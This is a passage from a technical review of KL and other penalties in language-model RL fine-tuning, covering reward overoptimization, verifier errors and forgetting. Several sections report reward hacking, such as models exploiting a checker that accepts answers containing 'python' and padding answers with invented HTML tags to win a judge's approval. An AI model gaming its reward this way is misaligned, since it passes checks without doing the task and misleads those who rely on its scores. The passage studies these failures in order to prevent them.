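The two coefficients roughly correspond to two kinds of error. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for lucky noise, and only a fraction

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

of any gain in the proxy is real. This has the same form as the best scaling factor for a noisy update. Such noise makes progress slower than it looks, which lowers $a$, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of $b$, to answers unlike the reward model's training data. A reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, for example, and keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

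A fixed reward model has the same flaws for every seed, so a model that exploits them shows a systematic side effect.

### The penalty against early stopping

Most of these RL runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its base. A stronger penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, but an unpenalized run had the same gold score when it passed that distance. At the same distance, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider.

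The penalty therefore fails the matched-shift test. If we take the gold score as the intended shift, trainers could get the same shift by stopping an unpenalized run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their RL algorithm, PPO, also limits how fast the model can move away from its own recent versions, so even the unpenalized runs were somewhat constrained. The comparison uses average scores and doesn't measure the spread between seeds.

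A more recent experiment supports using the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a learned reward model to train Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, and stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred to reference answers.

| Model size | Before RL | RL, no penalty | RL, KL penalty |
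|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Here early stopping alone did clearly worse than early stopping with a penalty. One possible reason is that the KL penalty mattered more because the algorithm made only one update per batch of answers and had nothing like PPO's built-in limit on policy changes.

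### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso ask whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results when the reward is wrong. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the base model. An error is *light-tailed* if its probability of exceeding $t$ falls at least exponentially fast as $t$ grows, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

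If the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty toward zero raises the expected utility without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. These policies are no more useful than the base model, because a light-tailed utility can hardly change over such a small divergence.

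A small calculation shows why. Suppose the base model's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case. If a tuned model raises that probability to $10/t$ and keeps the relative probabilities on each side of $t$ the same, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 points in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed case, whatever the value of $t$.

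| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has grown. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows far more slowly than $t$, so the product shrinks toward zero, whereas with a light tail it grows in proportion to $t$ and offsets the falling probability, so the product does not shrink toward zero. In the closed-form optimum, a heavy-tailed reward makes the total $Z$ infinite at every penalty strength, so there is no optimal policy.

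The theorem proves only that such policies exist; it doesn't show that training would find them. At a threshold of 1,000, the base model gives a suitable response once in a billion samples, so an ordinary training run would probably never produce one. Kwa and colleagues add that the problem can't occur when the reward is bounded, as it is with checkers that return only 0 or 1.

Open reward models also seem to have light tails. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, the scores were approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting, since a policy that answered with the best string 1 percent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove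 that the error is light-tailed too.

But Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, and heavy tails are probably not the reason. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and utility are not independent. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large errors, averaging zero, for ordinary ones. Nearly all the highest proxy scores then belong to ordinary answers whose errors happened to raise their scores, so the proxy fails however strictly we select, even though its errors have light tails.

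### What chi-squared charges for

The chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself where KL uses its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right).$$

A response that has become 1,000 times more likely contributes 6.9 times its new probability to the KL divergence and 999 times its new probability to chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed construction, the chi-squared divergence rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 as the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02. A chi-squared penalty therefore rules out this construction, which a KL penalty permits. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for Rényi divergences, a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$.

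Chi-squared also gives a lower limit on true improvement, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive in *Correlated Proxies*. Rescale the proxy reward $u$ and the true reward $v$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base model, and let $r$ be their correlation there. Then

$$u=r\,v+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;e,$$

where the error $e$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $v$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of $e$ by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. It follows that

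$$E_\pi[v]\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(E_\pi[u]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2=4$, the true reward has risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If $\chi^2=16$, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. To use the bound, trainers need an estimate of $r$, which they can get by having people judge a sample of the base model's answers.

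Under a chi-squared penalty of strength $\lambda$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\;k+\frac{r(y)}{2\lambda}\right),$$

where $r(y)$ is again the reward and $k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Probability grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially, so a small excess of reward matters less. In the earlier three-response example, the wanted response reaches at most 73 percent under any KL penalty, and the overrated one then gets 22 percent. A chi-squared penalty with $\lambda=0.063$ also gives the wanted response 73 percent but leaves the overrated one at 10 percent. At the same intended shift, chi-squared more than halves the error.

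But a chi-squared penalty suppresses rare intended behavior just as strongly. Raising a behavior to 90 percent from a base rate of 0.01 percent takes about 4.5 times as much KL divergence as raising it from 10 percent, but more than 1,000 times as much chi-squared divergence (about 8,100 instead of 7.1).

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the KL and chi-squared penalties in five environments with five seeds each, choosing the best strength for each penalty. In the language-model test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. RL without a penalty lowered the score from the base model's 16.37 to 9.16, while RL with a penalty raised it to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. The penalties also reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 0.80 to 0.27 with KL and 0.07 with chi-squared. However, they did not compare the penalties with early stopping, and in the other four environments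 chi-squared sometimes had a larger spread between seeds than KL.

For agents that take many steps, where the penalty applied mattered more. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a KL penalty on each action let the policy give slightly less insulin every time, and the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The true score was −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. A penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of state and action raised the score to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. When a model gives a single response to a prompt, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing these frequencies.

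Huang, Zhan and Xie (*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, 2024) studied training on a fixed set of preferences, where the model can't test its new answers. The errors then come from the limited sample, so they would change with a new one. The paper proves that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting in this setting. It proposes a one-line change to DPO that adds chi-squared regularization. The amount of data this method needs depends on how well the data cover one good policy, and the data don't have to cover every policy the model might learn.

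### Random errors and consistent exploits

Many developers now use RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program or a second model checks each answer. These checkers make mistakes too. Suppose that a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, at random. On average, correct answers then earn

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

more than wrong ones. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model still learns when $J$ is positive, only more slowly. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over.

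A KL penalty makes random errors more harmful, because the errors shrink the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect answers while $\beta$ stays fixed. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, a perfect checker would raise a base rate of 10 percent correct answers to 94 percent. If the checker misjudges 30 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones, that difference, $J$, falls from 1 to 0.4, and the optimum is only 45 percent correct. Multiplying $\beta$ by $J$, to get 0.08, would restore the original optimum.

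*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors in the reward mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget. El Mansouri and colleagues ran experiments with a KL penalty and no clipping, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that loss may come from the lack of clipping, since restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

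A consistent error is more dangerous, because the model can learn to trigger it. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training on exact rewards with training on a checker that accepted answers too readily. The faulty checker lowered the true reward in every replication.

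But a consistent flaw can also make runs differ, because whether a run exploits it depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 seeds collapsed against the same judge, mostly into empty answers. The flaw was identical for all ten seeds, yet they split evenly between collapsing and not collapsing, which is the most they could vary. A penalty that kept every run from exploiting the flaw would remove this variation.

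Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examined this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that multiplies single digits, so that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. Their checker accepted one wrong answer on each of 64 problems. In one condition the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, and in another it was the same for all of them. Before RL, about 13 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. The optimum under the KL penalty keeps this share unchanged, because accepted answers earn the same reward whether they are right or wrong.

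Training without a penalty did better than that when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. The checker rejected the answer on the other 63 problems, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, those rejections also made the answer less likely where it was accepted. The wrong share fell by 10 percentage points, and accuracy reached 97.8 percent. A KL penalty of 0.3 brought the wrong share back to its starting level and cut accuracy to 82.1 percent. When the checker accepted one wrong answer on every problem, there were no rejections to make it less likely, and the final wrong share varied from 2 to 56 percent across ten seeds. Pulling the wrong share toward its base level would lower it in the worst of those runs but raise it in the best.

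### Automatic checkers with and without the penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* also has the most direct recent comparison. It trained two Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school math. One reward came from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one and also scored the format. The other came from a small language model judge that could see the correct answer. The table shows true accuracy, with standard deviations where the paper ran three seeds.

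| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 56.2 ± 1.0% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented a severe failure in the larger model when the judge scored its answers. It did not help when a rule checked the answers, and it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. Without a penalty, models learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The smaller model's accuracy peaked early in that run, so stopping sooner would have avoided some of the damage.

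For the smaller model with the judge, the KL penalty more than halved the spread between seeds and slightly increased the gain in accuracy, as a selective regularizer should. With the rule, the gain shrank and the spread grew. Three seeds are too few to confirm either result. If the penalty had no effect on the spread, a reduction as large as the one with the judge would still occur about one time in six.

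The gradient penalty did best in all four rows. It penalizes the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the model would alter the reward a lot. The paper argues that such peaks are often errors in the reward. The penalty can permit a large intended shift because it doesn't hold the model near its base.

Correcting the reward can make the KL penalty unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty improved results considerably with an ordinary reward model, but training with the pessimistic one worked better without the penalty. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) used the base model's probabilities to recalibrate the reward. The recalibrated reward with no KL penalty ($\beta=0$)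 led to less hacking than an ordinary reward with $\beta=0.001$.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a KL penalty can't be relied on to reduce hacking while preserving correct answers. Two worlds could have the same checker even if the accepted answers that are correct in one are wrong in the other, and vice versa. The rewards would be identical, so training with the same penalty would produce the same model in both. Any change that made hacking rarer in one world would make correct answers rarer in the other. The penalty can help only if the base model already favors correct answers over hacks, and we can't tell from the rewards whether it does.

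Moya and colleagues also bound how much hacking can increase under the penalty. If the checker accepts a share $p_0$ of the base model's answers, the KL divergence stays below $(1-p_0)/\beta$, and the probability of a hack can change by at most the square root of half that divergence. With $p_0=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, this bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit the change. To guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points, $\beta$ would have to be at least 25, and the model would then learn almost nothing.

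Extra information about which answers are correct removes the obstacle. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary RL, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. They then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and added a correction that made the hacks they found less likely. With the correction, 95.2 percent of the answers were correct.

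## Does staying close to the base model prevent forgetting, and on which inputs?

A flawed reward causes damage on the training prompts, where trainers can look for it, but forgetting happens on other prompts. A model trained to answer finance questions may lose the ability to write working code, and no finance prompt will reveal the loss. A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its base only on finance prompts may not prevent that loss.

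### KL on the new task as a predictor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting after supervised fine-tuning and after RL. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO for the language models and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, for the robot model. They all used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. In mathematics and chemistry, the supervised runs used answers written by stronger models.

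They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering abilities such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions. At each method's best trade-offs between new and old tasks, RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones, while supervised training improved the new task but lost older abilities. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with large losses on the old tasks.

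To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat thousands of times. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. Using about 500 runs per method, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures of how much the network had changed. The table gives each curve's $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that it explains.

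| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the digits | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the digits | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

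Forward KL on the digits predicted forgetting on the clothing almost perfectly, regardless of the method or set of labels used. In the language models, a similar fit explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

The weak result for the Fisher-weighted distance is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on inputs from the old task. For small updates, this distance should therefore be close to the KL divergence on the inputs where the forgetting happened. Either the updates were too large for that approximation or the Fisher information estimate was too crude.

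### Why training on its own answers keeps a model close

Suppose a reward accepts a set $S$ of answers and rejects the rest. If we sample answers from the model $\pi$ and discard the rejected ones, the remaining answers follow

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(S)}\quad\text{for } y\in S,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=-\log\pi(S).$$

Of all distributions that are always correct, $q$ has the smallest reverse KL divergence from $\pi$. We can then fit the model to $q$, sample again and repeat. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this cycle converges to the always-correct policy nearest to the base model, and they argue that on-policy RL with a 0-or-1 reward amounts to the same cycle. The KL-penalized optimum $\pi^*$ approaches the same policy as $\beta$ goes to zero, so on-policy RL would need no explicit penalty to reach it.

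Real training doesn't meet all the proof's conditions. The proof requires a mathematical family of policies that neural networks do not generally form, as the paper acknowledges. It also assumes that each round fits the model to $q$ almost completely, whereas RL takes small gradient steps. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers, with probabilities of 30 and 10 percent, and one wrong answer with probability 60 percent. The nearest always-correct policy keeps the 3-to-1 ratio, so it gives the more common correct answer 75 percent of the time. If we follow the exact policy gradient in tiny steps, with one adjustable score per answer, that answer makes up about 96 percent of the correct ones by the time accuracy reaches 99 percent.

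That model is still fairly close to its base, with a reverse KL divergence of 1.02 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.86 nats at that accuracy. A model that learned to give only the rarer answer would be 2.2 nats away. Supervised training can easily cause such a shift, because the examples come from a person or model and need not be answers that the base model already favors.

Shenfeld and colleagues could test this directly on the digit task because they could calculate the best labels for supervised training. These "oracle" labels follow the base model's probabilities after the wrong answers are removed. If the base model gives the even labels a total of 90 percent for an image of a 4, split equally, each even label gets 20 percent in the oracle distribution, which is 0.11 nats from the base model. One of the ordinary label sets used 0 for every even digit, which is 1.7 nats from the base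 model. Supervised training on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL did. Supervised training on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depended on which answers the network learned, not on whether it learned them through RL.

RL also differs from supervised training by making wrong answers less likely. On the chemistry questions, an RL method that used only its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that used wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training.

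In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. RL raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points with no average drop on the other tasks. In a separate test of ordinary conversation, the model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6 percent to zero after supervised training and was 42.0 percent after RL.

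These RL runs included a KL penalty with $\beta=0.05$. Removing it barely changed the trade-off, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. A penalty on the training prompts has little further effect if the training data already keep the model close to the base model.

Chen and colleagues also found a case that the theorem doesn't explain. They sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model and kept the correct ones for supervised training. Those answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to the initial model, yet the models forgot severely. After this supervised training on general-knowledge questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a forward KL divergence of 39.3 from its base, compared with 4.1 after RL.

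Sampling noise is a plausible cause of the forgetting. Five samples poorly represent a distribution over long answers, and two passes through them push the model toward their particular wordings. The samples may also cause forgetting by going out of date as the model changes. Drawing new samples at the start of each pass, which would help with both problems, reduced the forgetting to little or none. If noise is the cause, each run would learn different accidental wordings but still lose older abilities, much as every CLIP run lost accuracy on shifted images by moving in a different direction.

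RL can also cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues simulated a model as two bell curves, one for old behavior and one that could adapt to a new task. RL moved the second curve to its target and left the first in place, whereas supervised training lost about an eighth of the overlap with the old behavior. But RL also began to cause forgetting when the target was farther away. With a single curve, RL caused more forgetting than supervised training, because learning anything meant moving the whole distribution.

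### Where the prediction weakens

Across the models, methods and tasks in *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between forward KL on the new task and forgetting was only 0.52. A straight line with that correlation explains 27 percent of the variation. (Shenfeld and colleagues fitted curves, so their 71 percent is not strictly comparable.)

KL divergence from the base model varied greatly between tasks. RL on Countdown moved the small Llama model 70.6 from its base without any forgetting, while supervised training on general knowledge moved it 48.4 and lowered its performance on other tasks by 28.9 points. Within each task, RL always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But among the supervised runs on general knowledge, the ones that moved farther forgot less. KL was therefore more useful for distinguishing RL from supervised training than for ranking different kinds of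 supervised training.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, even found some negative correlations between KL on the training text and losses in instruction following and mathematics. They taught chat models new facts by training them on either 5,000 invented news passages or about 3,200 biomedical texts from a collection called BioASQ, and calculated the correlations for two models. On the news passages, the four correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. On BioASQ, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55.

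Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, and none did. BioASQ also caused less forgetting than the news passages, so there was less variation to explain. These results cast doubt on a universal law, but they are too weak to establish the reverse.

### Why a good predictor can make a poor penalty

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that penalizing KL prevents forgetting. In the digit task, every successful run has to stop giving wrong labels, and this intended shift takes at least 0.11 nats of divergence in the example above. Runs differ mainly in how much further they diverge by adopting arbitrary labels, and forgetting accompanies this excess.

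The oracle labels remove the excess without weakening the intended shift. A penalty added to supervised training can't do that, because the training data still contain the arbitrary labels. If every even digit is labeled 0 in the data, a forward KL penalty with $\lambda=1$ puts the model halfway between the data and its base, which halves both the intended shift and the arbitrary one. The model then labels a 4 as 0 in 59 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent in the base model, and gives wrong labels in 5 percent of cases instead of none.

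A small divergence between two models on the training prompts is also weak evidence that they behave alike on other prompts, since they can agree on every finance question and differ completely when asked for code.

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning about financial reports, with a reverse KL penalty toward the base model on the tokens of the training answers. The table shows the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new finance questions and its average score on five older benchmarks, where the base model scored 78.0.

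| Penalty strength | Finance questions | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4% | 23.6 |
| 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2 |
| 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3 |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6 |

Weaker penalties left the forgetting almost unchanged. The strongest penalty reduced the finance score and made the forgetting much worse, with the coding score falling from 24.4 to zero. It is unclear why regularizing toward the base model would do this.

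On science questions, the score for older abilities was 62.5, 60.1 and 64.3 at the same three strengths, while accuracy on the new task fell from 81.7 to 75.9 percent. Making the penalty 100 times stronger did little to improve retention. Without an unpenalized run to compare against, we can't tell whether the penalty helped at all.

Learning the finance task didn't require forgetting older abilities. Chavan and colleagues also tried restricting each update to the weakest directions of the weight matrices. The resulting model scored 73.0 percent on finance questions and kept its older abilities at about the base model's level.

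### Penalizing change on other text

*Forgetting in Language Models* applies the penalty to different inputs. Its training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,E_{x\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The first term is ordinary supervised training on the new task. The second is a forward KL penalty on text $x$ sampled from a frozen copy of the base model. This is a form of *replay*, which normally means mixing old training data into the new. Developers seldom release their pretraining data, but a language model can generate similar text to use instead.

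In one experiment, a model with 205 million parameters was trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics but forgot much of the web text. The KL penalty with $\lambda=10$ nearly eliminated the forgetting, and it worked as well on text generated by the model as on real pretraining text. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and no replay, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the well-known finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less doesn't hold in every setting.

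In a harder test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already trained to chat, was fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Chat models may be unable to write realistic user prompts for their own replay, but when this one was given only the token that marks the start of a document, it produced scientific abstracts, stories and Python programs that resembled pretraining data. A KL penalty on this text almost completely prevented drops in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the model still learned Verilog.

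The KL penalty worked equally well on the open pretraining text of OLMo 3, another developer's model. But training on that text with the usual prediction objective caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. This is probably because the usual objective teaches the model unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions on that text.

On self-generated text, next-token prediction and a KL penalty have the same average gradient. The prediction loss is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the single right answer, while the KL penalty compares full probability distributions. The paper attributes KL's better results on self-generated text to this difference in noise.

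The Verilog experiment measured only knowledge and science, so it doesn't show that replaying document-like text protects a model's behavior in chats. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on documents most harmed instruction following, mathematics and coding, the abilities that had improved most between pretraining and the finished chat model. Scores on knowledge tests fell little.

### When the model has no room left

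Replay cannot protect everything if the model has no spare capacity. Standard language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes. *Forgetting in Language Models* trained models of this size on English for different lengths of time and then fine-tuned them on Spanish.

One model was pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common amount for efficient pretraining. With a KL penalty on self-generated text, it improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. Another was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens. Every gain in Spanish made its English worse, and the penalty only changed the balance between the two languages. In a related comparison, models with little spare capacity reached a fixed Spanish loss under a weak penalty but forgot a great deal. Under a strong penalty, they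 failed to reach that loss within 100 passes through the data.

When the model had spare capacity, replay had an advantage over lowering the learning rate. It let the model train at a high learning rate without most of the usual forgetting. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting at the same Spanish loss, but they needed proportionally more steps and could match replay only with much more computation. Below a certain rate, there was no further benefit.

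These capacity results come from very small models, and experiments on larger ones don't show a consistent effect of size. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But Riemer and colleagues found that larger models forgot more. Their 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and ended below the starting score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They chose the learning rate using a 3-billion-parameter model, so it may have been too high for the largest one.

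Spare capacity may still matter in practice, because some small commercial models have been trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, more than the saturated model in the Spanish experiment.

### How much do the inputs explain?

The shrinkage formula for the KL penalty suggests why the choice of inputs matters. A direction keeps a share $c/(c+\lambda f)$ of its shift. In supervised training, $f$ is about equal to $c$ on the training inputs but can be very different from $c$ on other inputs. The invented example below uses $\lambda=1$ and three directions.

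| What the direction affects | $c$ | $f$ on other inputs | Kept with penalty on training inputs | Kept with penalty on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the new task | 10 | 0.1 | 50% | 99% |
| Mainly other behavior | 0.1 | 10 | 50% | 1% |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

A penalty on the training inputs shrinks the new skill and the unwanted changes equally. A penalty on other inputs removes almost all unwanted changes to other behavior and almost none of the new skill. In the third direction, the new task and the old behavior conflict, and neither choice of inputs resolves this. A model near capacity presumably has many such directions.

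The finance and Verilog experiments fit this account. But they also differ in model, task, KL direction and penalty strength, so the inputs may not be the only reason their results differ.

Riemer and colleagues' results fit less well. They trained low-rank adapters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text and composing headlines, with 1,000 examples per task. The adapters had less than 0.5 percent as many parameters as the model, yet ordinary training lowered scores on older benchmarks by an average of 15.4 points. The researchers then added a reverse KL penalty on the training inputs, or mixed in one passage of open web text per training example as approximate replay. The table shows averages over four model sizes.

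| Training | Loss of older abilities | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| KL, $\beta=0.001$ | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL, $\beta=0.01$ | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Web text | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Web text and KL, $\beta=0.001$ | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Web text and KL, $\beta=0.01$ | −0.1 | 1.5 |

With $\beta=0.01$, the KL penalty removed 92 percent of the forgetting and kept 72 percent of the gain, even though it applied to the training inputs. Uniform shrinkage of the update doesn't readily explain this. If the penalty had shrunk the whole update to 72 percent of its length, and forgetting grew with the square of that length, about 8 points of forgetting would have remained, but only 1.2 did.

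The gain on the new tasks may have leveled off early, since the models already scored about 81 on them before training. A small part of the update may have produced most of the gain, while the rest mainly caused forgetting. At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty nearly halved the forgetting without reducing the gain, which supports this explanation. But if this is right, stopping training early or lowering the learning rate might have worked just as well.

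Riemer and colleagues offer another explanation, that the penalty discourages the model from learning incidental features of the prompts. If so, the penalty would selectively remove noise, because those features would differ in another sample of 1,000 examples. However, the scores are averages over seven seeds, so they don't show whether the penalty made the runs more alike.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also found a case where a KL penalty on the training text helped, and compared it with a lower learning rate. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on the news passages. The last column averages scores on instruction following, mathematics and coding.

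| Training | New knowledge | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 60.3 |
| Ordinary | 44.6 | 48.1 |
| KL penalty | 37.4 | 58.6 |
| Lower learning rate | 38.5 | 59.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the forgetting but lost about 40 percent of the new knowledge. Lowering the learning rate did slightly better on both measures, so the penalty fails the matched-shift test here. The penalty was also unreliable: on the same passages, it left an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worse at following instructions than ordinary fine-tuning did.

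None of these papers changed only the inputs on which it computed the penalty. Such an experiment would have to match the runs on their new-task scores and repeat them with several seeds. Results also differ on whether text generated by the model itself works for replay. Riemer and colleagues found that it was not varied enough to help much, whereas in *Forgetting in Language Models* it worked as well as real data. The sampling method may explain the difference.

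Trainers can choose suitable inputs only if they know where the model should stay the same. This is easy when they are training it to write Verilog, because almost any other text will do. It is harder when they want a chatbot to be brief in every conversation. Penalizing divergence from the base model on its long chat answers would oppose that change. Applying the penalty to stories and scientific abstracts instead would allow brevity but might not protect the chatbot's courtesy.

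Trainers can avoid this conflict by changing the target of the penalty. To teach new facts, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave a frozen copy of the model the beginning of a document and had it predict the next sentence. They then trained the model to match those predictions without the beginning. The two sets of predictions differ only because of the information in the missing text, so minimizing the KL divergence between them teaches the model the new facts while preserving its other behavior.

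They compared the new method with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct on the news passages, choosing each method's learning rate so that older abilities fell only slightly. The new method scored 44.2 on the new facts, compared with 36.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and mathematics, but the new method scored 5.5 points lower on coding.

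## Do weight decay and distance penalties separate signal from noise?

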